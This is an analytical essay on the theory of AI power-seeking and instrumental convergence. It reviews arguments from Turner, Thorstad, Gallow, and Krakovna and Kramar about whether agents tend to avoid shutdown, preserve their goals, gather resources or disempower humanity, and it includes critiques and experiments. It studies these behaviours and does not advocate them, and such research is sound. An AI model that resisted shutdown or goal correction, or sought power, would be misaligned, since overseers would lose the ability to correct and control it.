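Economists ran into a similar problem when they tried to measure how much freedom of choice a menu offers without asking what anyone wants from it. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu considered rankings of finite menus that meet three conditions:

- All menus with only one option offer the same amount of freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
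- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions is the one that counts options. Each condition sounds reasonable, but the third is doubtful because the same new option can add much more to one set of options than to another. Suppose one commuter can travel only by train and another only by red car. By the first condition, they have equal freedom. If each also gets a blue car, the third condition implies that they still have equal freedom, although the first commuter can now choose between a train and a car and the second can choose only the color of a car.

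Counting kinds of transport instead of vehicles would fix this example, but not every case, because similarity comes in degrees. A paint shop could paint vehicles in a hundred shades between red and blue, each hard to tell from the next, and any division of those shades into kinds would be arbitrary.

The averages behind POWER handle duplicates better than a simple count does, as long as the modeler gives duplicates the same utility. Suppose the utilities of the train and the red car are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that the better of the two is worth 2/3 on average. Adding a blue car raises the average to 3/4 if its utility is a third independent draw, but leaves it at 2/3 if its utility always equals the red car's. A menu of just the two cars is worth 2/3 on average if their utilities are independent and 1/2 if they are always equal. Dreamland's ten states count as ten options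 in the average only because the modeler has assumed that their rewards are independent.

### Ways to choose a grain

A modeler could count two outcomes as different whenever the world differs physically in any way. This assumes that an agent is as likely to care about the arrangement of dust on the floor as about whether a parcel arrives. It also tends to undo the results it is meant to support. If the physical state of the world retains a trace of everything the agent did, different sequences of actions always lead to different states, and neither choice is favored, as in the last row of the robot's table.

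Agents also can't control the world in that much detail. Suppose each of an agent's options spreads its probability evenly over a different set of a million microscopic arrangements, and the utility of each arrangement is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An option's expected utility is then the average of a million such numbers. These averages typically differ by less than a thousandth, so the agent would be almost indifferent between all its options.

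Turner defends a more practical version of this approach. Some critics had asked why the "game over" screen in Pac-Man couldn't stand for an enormous number of states, which would make dying attractive. He replied that the rules of the game and the program's way of encoding the screen determine how many states there are, so the critics' suggestion is a factual claim about the program, and it is false. This fixes the number of states for a given program, but somebody still has to choose the encoding. Adding a log of a robot's own actions to its encoding, for example, changes the structure of its states but not its environment. Turner's approach also assumes that the agent's goal can depend on anything the encoding distinguishes, with no distinction more likely to matter than another. For a robot with a high-resolution camera, every recorded flicker of light would be as likely to matter as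 any other difference.

Another option is to distinguish outcomes only where people would care about the difference. All of Dreamland then becomes a single outcome, as do the red car and the blue car for most commuters. This assumes that an agent's goals are defined in terms of human categories such as money, injuries and deliveries. The assumption is plausible for a system that has learned from human writing, but such a system may also have picked up some of our attitudes toward those categories. If so, a version of its goals that swaps "injured" with "unharmed" is much less likely than the original, and we no longer have a reason to count every relabeling equally.

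A different criterion follows from Wentworth's point that a player's long-term prospects in a strategy game depend mainly on a few resource counts. He has also suggested deriving the notion of a resource from this kind of structure. If an agent makes decisions in several loosely connected areas of life, and only a little summary information passes between them, that information would describe its resources. A household's bank balance, for example, might connect its decisions about work with its decisions about holidays.

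By this criterion, two present states are the same if they leave the agent with the same possibilities for distant events. A robot with 100 possible paint colors and three possible battery levels has 300 combinations, but if only the battery level affects later deliveries, the modeler needs to distinguish only three states. Dreamland becomes a single state because counting sheep there doesn't affect anything outside.

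This approach assumes that the agent cares about distant events and doesn't care much about its paint, its manner of acting or what happens inside Dreamland. Byrnes makes the same assumption explicit in the comments on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. He thinks the discussion would be clearer if people talked about agents that care about the future instead of agents that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. In his view, instrumental convergence follows from caring about the future, at least when the agent has no overriding concerns.

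The modeler still has to decide how finely to distinguish the distant events, but that decision matters less here because many comparisons of resources don't require relabeling outcomes. A robot with a full battery can usually drain it and then do whatever a robot with a half-empty one can do, and merging distant outcomes can't reverse that advantage. This makes resources a more reliable basis than a count of states for predictions about agents that care about the distant future. However, the criterion discards the differences that matter most to an agent that mainly cares about how it acts.

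Finally, the modeler can keep the fine grain and use a probability distribution over goals that treats similar states alike. Suppose that with probability c all the Dreamland states have the same reward, which is a single random draw, and that otherwise their rewards are independent. The best state is then in Dreamland with probability

c × 1/3 + (1 − c) × k/(k + 2)

With ten Dreamland states and c = 0.9, this probability is about 0.38, compared with 0.83 when all the rewards are independent. If c is above 3/4, the probability stays below one half however large Dreamland is. This assumes that the agent's goals follow the modeler's judgment of which states are similar. An agent with an unusual interest in sheep would be an exception, and c is the modeler's confidence that the agent isn't such an exception.

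Such a distribution isn't symmetric, so Tarsney's theorems no longer apply to it. The theorems of Turner and colleagues still apply, but their result becomes misleading. Suppose c = 1, so that the ten Dreamland states always have equal rewards and each of the two ordinary states has its own. Relabeling the states changes which ten of the twelve have equal rewards, which gives 66 possible distributions. In 45 of them, Dreamland is more likely than the ordinary pair to contain a best state. In 20 the two are equally likely to, and in only one is the ordinary pair more likely to. The count therefore favors Dreamland by 45 to 1, even though the modeler believes the one distribution that favors the ordinary pair.

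A simplicity prior, which gives more weight to goals that take fewer words or symbols to state, avoids the need to judge which states are similar. It would give little weight to most arbitrary goals over histories, since the shortest description of such a goal is often a long list. It assumes that the process that produces the agent tends to give it simple goals. Turner doubts that the prior would necessarily restore convergence, because many simple goals also refer to the record of actions. For example, "Press X every time" is a very short goal, and the three-step robot can achieve it perfectly by shutting down at the first step, provided the record continues afterwards.

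## Whether larger option sets predict what trained systems do

Choosing a grain settles which of two positions offers more options, but an agent may still have no inclination to go there. In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers from the usefulness of certain things that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the premise from the inference and adds a stronger claim, which an argument for catastrophe needs:

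- Goal Realization: some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

### From useful to pursued

Agents with several goals are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for the sake of one. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

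A made-up example shows how much the three claims differ. Suppose the proceeds of a first bank robbery would add 0.3 to the value of an agent's later options, those of a second 0.15, and those of a third 0.075. If the agent counts each robbery as a loss of 0.5, it robs no banks. If it counts each as a loss of 0.1, it robs two. Money is useful to it in both cases. Only an agent with almost no objection to robbery would keep robbing banks, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true only if many agents are like that.

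Tarsney says he isn't defending the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky. He expects his results to be most predictive when an agent could gain near-absolute power. Such power would be worth more than the proceeds of a robbery, but taking it would also do more harm, which would weigh against it for an agent that cares about people.

A common reply is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad answers that this definition is too broad. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. The argument works only if the agents give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or want something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm. He accepts that training will produce some misalignment,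 but sees no good argument that it will be this severe.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern a different step of the argument. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't switch off an agent that was trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that the agent would try to do so. He finds little support in the theorems for Turner and colleagues' conjecture about agents accumulating resources.

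### One agent and its relabelings

Another problem with theorems that count relabelings is that an actual agent has only one set of values. In Thorstad's example, which uses the eight-state environment, the agent assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each state of the left room, 1 to each state of the right room and 0 to the start and the two halls. It does best by shutting down. If we swap shutdown's value with that of a state in either room, a patient agent goes to that room instead.

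These eight numbers have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For an agent that cares only about long-run average reward, 1,210 arrangements favor one of the rooms, 321 favor shutdown and 149 produce a tie. The agent with the original values still shuts down. Thorstad calls facts about relabelings motivationally inert, because an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them.

He thinks the most natural way to make the count relevant is to argue that the agent is lucky to favor shutdown, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements of values. He responds with an example in which he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who would rather rob her, but he doesn't think he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder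 to his options would greatly increase the number of arrangements that favor crime, without making him much more likely to have turned out a criminal.

The count still has a limited use for a developer. Suppose training produces the shutdown-favoring values 95% of the time and a random rearrangement of them otherwise. The probability that the agent strictly prefers a room is then 0.05 × 1,210/1,680, or about 3.6%. The count gives the share of failures that are dangerous, but the 5% has to come from knowledge of the training. Even this limited use depends on failures being random rearrangements, and Thorstad thinks a system that can learn about morality would be very unlikely to acquire most of those rearrangements.

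### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that the desires of an agent, Sia, are drawn at random, and asks what would follow. He makes three assumptions about the draw: we expect every outcome to satisfy Sia equally well; any outcome is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount; and knowing how much she likes some outcomes gives us no information about how much she likes others.

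If Sia makes a single choice between any two acts, such as building a weapon and watering the plants, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more than two acts to choose from or will face later choices.

The first is toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single outcome with certainty, and two others each spread their probability evenly over four outcomes. If the acts share no outcomes, and Sia's desires are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the certain act is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Averaging over four outcomes tends to pull an act's expected utility toward the middle, so the uncertain acts are less often the best and also less often the worst.

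Sia is also biased toward keeping her desires, at least in many simple cases. Suppose she can choose between two prizes, or first change her desires so that she will choose the first prize. If she cares about whether her desires change as well as about the prizes, she can bring about three outcomes: either prize with her old desires, or the first prize with new ones. When all three are equally likely to be her favorite, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the general principle behind such results. They argue that instrumental rationality, the ability to choose suitable means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

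Finally, Sia favors acts that can lead to more choices later. Suppose a game offers her a different prize each day for ten days and ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favorite, she waits on the first day 90% of the time. This tendency is closest to the claim that agents keep their options open, but it differs from a bias toward staying alive. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again.

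Suppose the game allows at most two pulls, every way it can end is a separate outcome, and Sia commits to a plan at the start. If her desires are independent and normally distributed, she pulls the trigger at least once about 64% of the time. The safe option here leaves her with nothing more to choose, so this is consistent with Tarsney's result about survival, in which the survivor has further choices and the destroyed agent has none.

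The 64% figure relies heavily on the independence assumption, as the Dreamland example did. Under that assumption, how much Sia likes being alive after one pull is unrelated to how much she likes being alive after two. If she instead values all the ways of surviving equally and all the ways of dying equally, she pulls the trigger only if she prefers death, which is true half the time, so the extra choices have no effect.

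The bias toward more choices can also conflict with the bias against chance. In a reply to a reader, Gallow says he has no idea which would be stronger in the reader's example. Suppose one branch leads to a choice between two certain outcomes, and another to a choice among three acts that each spread their probability evenly over nine outcomes. Sia would take the second branch 60% of the time if all five acts had certain outcomes, but with the added uncertainty she takes it only about 38% of the time.

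It is unclear whether a randomly chosen goal would make Sia more likely to disempower people. Removing them might preserve her choices by preventing interference. But Gallow points out that other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions on her, so a future without people might contain fewer choices. A plan to eliminate them would also depend on how they responded, and might leave more to chance than the alternatives. Even if random goals did favor disempowering people, that bias wouldn't by itself make her likely to do it. Similarly, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either.

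### Decision procedures that can be retargeted

The 2021 theorems cover optimal policies, and Gallow's agent maximizes expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace both requirements with a weaker one called retargetability. The argument has four steps:

1. Treat the way an agent makes decisions as a procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. For each setting, the procedure gives the probability that the agent ends up in a set of outcomes A and the probability that it ends up in another set B.
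2. Permute the setting, for example by exchanging the utilities of two outcomes.
3. Look for a single permutation that turns every setting under which A is more likely into one under which B is more likely. If there is one, the procedure is retargetable from A to B.
4. Pair each setting that favors A with its permuted version. No two settings share a partner, so in every orbit at least as many settings favor B as favor A.

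If n different permutations all have this effect, and no two ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. The modeler may exclude some settings as implausible or impossible, so the argument also requires that the permuted settings be allowed.

The proof does not assume that the agent chooses well. Suppose a simplified game of Pac-Man can end with Pac-Man being eaten by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple, and each ending has a different utility. A contains only being eaten, and B contains the two fruit endings.

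| How the agent chooses | Relabelings under which fruit is more likely |
|---|---|
| Picks the ending with the highest utility | 4 of 6 |
| Picks the ending with the lowest utility | 4 of 6 |
| Picks an ending at random | 6 of 6 |
| Always runs into the ghost | 0 of 6 |

The second agent gets the worst result available every time, yet it avoids the ghost under as many relabelings as the first. The last agent isn't retargetable, because no change to the utilities affects its choice. Turner and Tadepalli also show that a simple learner is retargetable. It starts without knowing the actions' rewards, usually repeats the best action so far but sometimes experiments, and then settles on the action with the highest estimated reward.

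Dropping the optimality assumption makes the result more general but weakens the meaning of "seeking power". The random agent reaches the fruit two thirds of the time because two of the three endings are fruit, not because it is trying to keep its options open. To conclude that an agent would overcome obstacles to stay alive, we need to know that it can plan and has a goal that requires its survival.

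The prediction also depends on which rewards the modeler permutes. Turner and Tadepalli show this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose the player has five possible first moves, and all except climbing down the ladder lead to death. If the agent picks the first move with the highest reward, permuting rewards among moves favors the four fatal moves over the safe one by at least four to one. If the agent instead chooses based on the reward for what is on the screen much later, permuting rewards among those screens favors survival. Choosing between these opposite predictions requires knowing which kind of goal the training produces.

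The next question is whether an agent would leave the temple's first room. After 1,000 steps, far more screens are possible outside the room than inside, because the agent's location, score and inventory can all vary. If the agent chooses the final screen with the highest reward, the settings that favor leaving outnumber those that favor staying by a factor of at least the ratio of outside screens to inside ones, rounded down.

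In their reinforcement learning example, Turner and Tadepalli reward the agent for each item it is carrying at the end of the game. Suppose a key is worth 5 and a sword 2. The agent can get the key without leaving the first room, but the sword is further away. If a learner stays in the room, swapping the two rewards will make it go and get the sword, provided it knows how to reach it. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the room, so swapping the rewards makes no difference. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, can probably find many more combinations of items. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, since systems are useful partly because they can be aimed at many different tasks.

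This is a semi-formal argument about the game, not the result of a training experiment. It also has a gap for very good learners. The agent could carry both items, which would be worth 7 before and after the exchange, so a perfect optimizer would leave the room either way. Exchanging the rewards changes behavior only if the learner misses this combination, and we can't tell from the rewards alone what such a learner will do.

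In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that reinforcement learning agents were not dangerous because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. They expected sufficiently advanced training to produce agents that seek power under most reward settings. That prediction goes beyond the theorem by assuming that different rewards instill different internal goals and that the reward settings developers use resemble most settings.

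### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the second assumption by counting only the goals that training leaves open. This training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent takes the best available action in each training state. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of these reward functions, and that each is equally likely.

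One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior was consistent with both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent that enters a situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. There, it can shut down or carry on. Since training never tested the rewards of the new states, we can rearrange them without changing how well a goal fits the training. The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly.

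Suppose the agent can first reach such a state on its second move and return to it every four moves after that. With a discount rate of 0.9, the discounted visits to that state, counted from the first move, total 0.9/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 2.6. Shutdown gives its reward only once in this model, so if shutdown was the best choice, its reward must have been higher than that of the repeatable state. After the two rewards are exchanged, the repeatable state has the higher reward and the agent collects it more often, so carrying on is better than shutting down.

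If n states qualify, carrying on is better than shutting down for at least n times as many goals as the reverse. Krakovna and Kramar express this as a share of n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine states. More states qualify as the agent becomes more patient. With a discount rate of 0.5, the state in the example has only about 0.53 discounted visits, so it doesn't qualify.

Some of the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from how Krakovna and Kramar model it. If shutdown gave its reward at every step, as in the eight-state environment, it would be worth ten times its reward at a discount rate of 0.9. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 1 and the repeatable state has a reward of 0.5. After exchanging the two rewards, shutting down would be worth 5 and carrying on to the repeatable state about 2.6, so the exchange would no longer change the agent's choice. They also assume that no reward is negative.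 An agent that expects only penalties if it carries on would have a reason to shut down.

The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely is harder to defend, and CoinRun is evidence against it. A reward function that assigns arbitrary values to unfamiliar levels fits the training as well as one that rewards reaching the end of every level, and there are vastly more of the arbitrary ones. An agent with a goal drawn at random from all the compatible goals would probably head for some arbitrary spot in a new level, but the CoinRun agent applied a simple rule from its training.

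An agent that wants to reach the end of the level still has a reason to avoid shutdown until it gets there. But we can infer this directly from its goal, without counting other goals. Krakovna and Kramar would like others to examine their simplifying assumptions, including that agents learn goals at all and that those goals are chosen at random.

### Counting goals and training networks

Turner now rejects this use of counting. In the online memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he writes that he "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving power-seeking theorems because he mistakenly believed that reinforcement learning creates systems that seek to maximize reward. In the most useful modern methods, he argues, reward is a tool that controls how strongly each experience changes the network. An increase in a system's reward during training doesn't show that the system seeks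 reward. A footnote describes him as an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" and names the 2021 and 2022 papers as his contributions.

The memo mainly criticizes a different counting argument. That argument concludes that training will probably produce AI systems that hide their true aims, because more of the possible systems that would score well hide their aims than don't. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the same reasoning to ordinary learning. Of the functions that fit a set of training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed. If training picked a function at random from those that fit, neural networks would almost never generalize.

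Belrose and Pope test this against a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add four-digit numbers. If the inputs run from 0 to 9,999, there are 19,999 possible sums, so a function chosen at random from those that fit the training examples would answer about one new problem in 20,000 correctly. The share of such functions that solve more than half of the new problems is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. The network still learned to add numbers it hadn't seen.

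This is a strong objection to any argument that infers the likely result of training directly from the number of functions or goals. Counting gives every function equal weight, but training favors some enormously over others. Turner suggests that a better argument would have to estimate how much of the space of network settings produces each kind of behavior. That is much harder because many different settings can produce the same function, and he doesn't think anyone understands the space well enough to do it.

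The addition example removes a reason to expect power-seeking, but it doesn't show that training favors harmless goals. Turner makes the same point about hidden aims. His memo also excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When a reader asked about long training on rich tasks that reward results, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea because it might well produce agents with broad aims. He also worries about people building agents from existing models and assigning them large projects. In both cases, the concern comes from what people train or instruct the system to do, not from the number of goals it might have had.

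### What trained agents have done

A small 2022 experiment that Thorstad discusses shows how hard it can be to tell from an agent's behavior whether it cares about its options. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored chests. A measure of resource acquisition would count this as power-seeking, since keys increase what the agent can do. But an agent that gathered keys to keep its options open would eventually use them. This agent had apparently learned to value keys for themselves, because collecting them accompanied success in training.

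The other agent learned to harvest trees in an environment where they were plentiful and cutting them down quickly worked well. In new environments, it cut them so fast that it destroyed the forest, which reduced its own future options. In both cases, what the agent did during training predicts its later behavior better than the size of its option set does.

Thorstad argues that such examples depend on very simple systems, and that models trained on a large share of human writing are less likely to make such mistakes. He put three questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best. He first asked it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research, as a machine does in an example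 by Stuart Russell. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and end suffering without creating unnecessary harm. Finally, he asked about collecting keys without opening chests, and it answered that this would be a poor strategy because the game gave points only for opened chests.

The answers are evidence that the model could recognize a bad interpretation of a goal, but weaker evidence about what it would do. Thorstad asked it to describe its conduct and didn't give it resources to take or a shutdown to avoid. His cancer question also named the harmful plan, so it didn't test whether the model would look for one. A model could give the same answers because it has adopted humane aims, because its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests, or because it imitates how a decent person would reply.

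Suppose a language model manages deliveries in a simulation and can take over a second depot. In one version, many parcels are due next week and the depot would help. In another, the last parcel goes out today and the depot is useless. A third version rewards late deliveries, and the depot is useful again. A model that takes the depot only when it serves the assigned goal is responding to the value of the extra options. If it takes the depot in all three versions, it may be imitating the ambitious managers in its training data or following a habit from earlier tasks. If it takes the depot only when the prompt tells it to succeed at any cost, the simplest explanation is that it is following instructions.

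A model that passes this test might still keep the depot only because it serves the goal the user assigned. To find out whether the model values options for purposes of its own, the experimenter would have to leave the goal open, or assign one that conflicts with keeping the depot, and see whether the model still keeps it.
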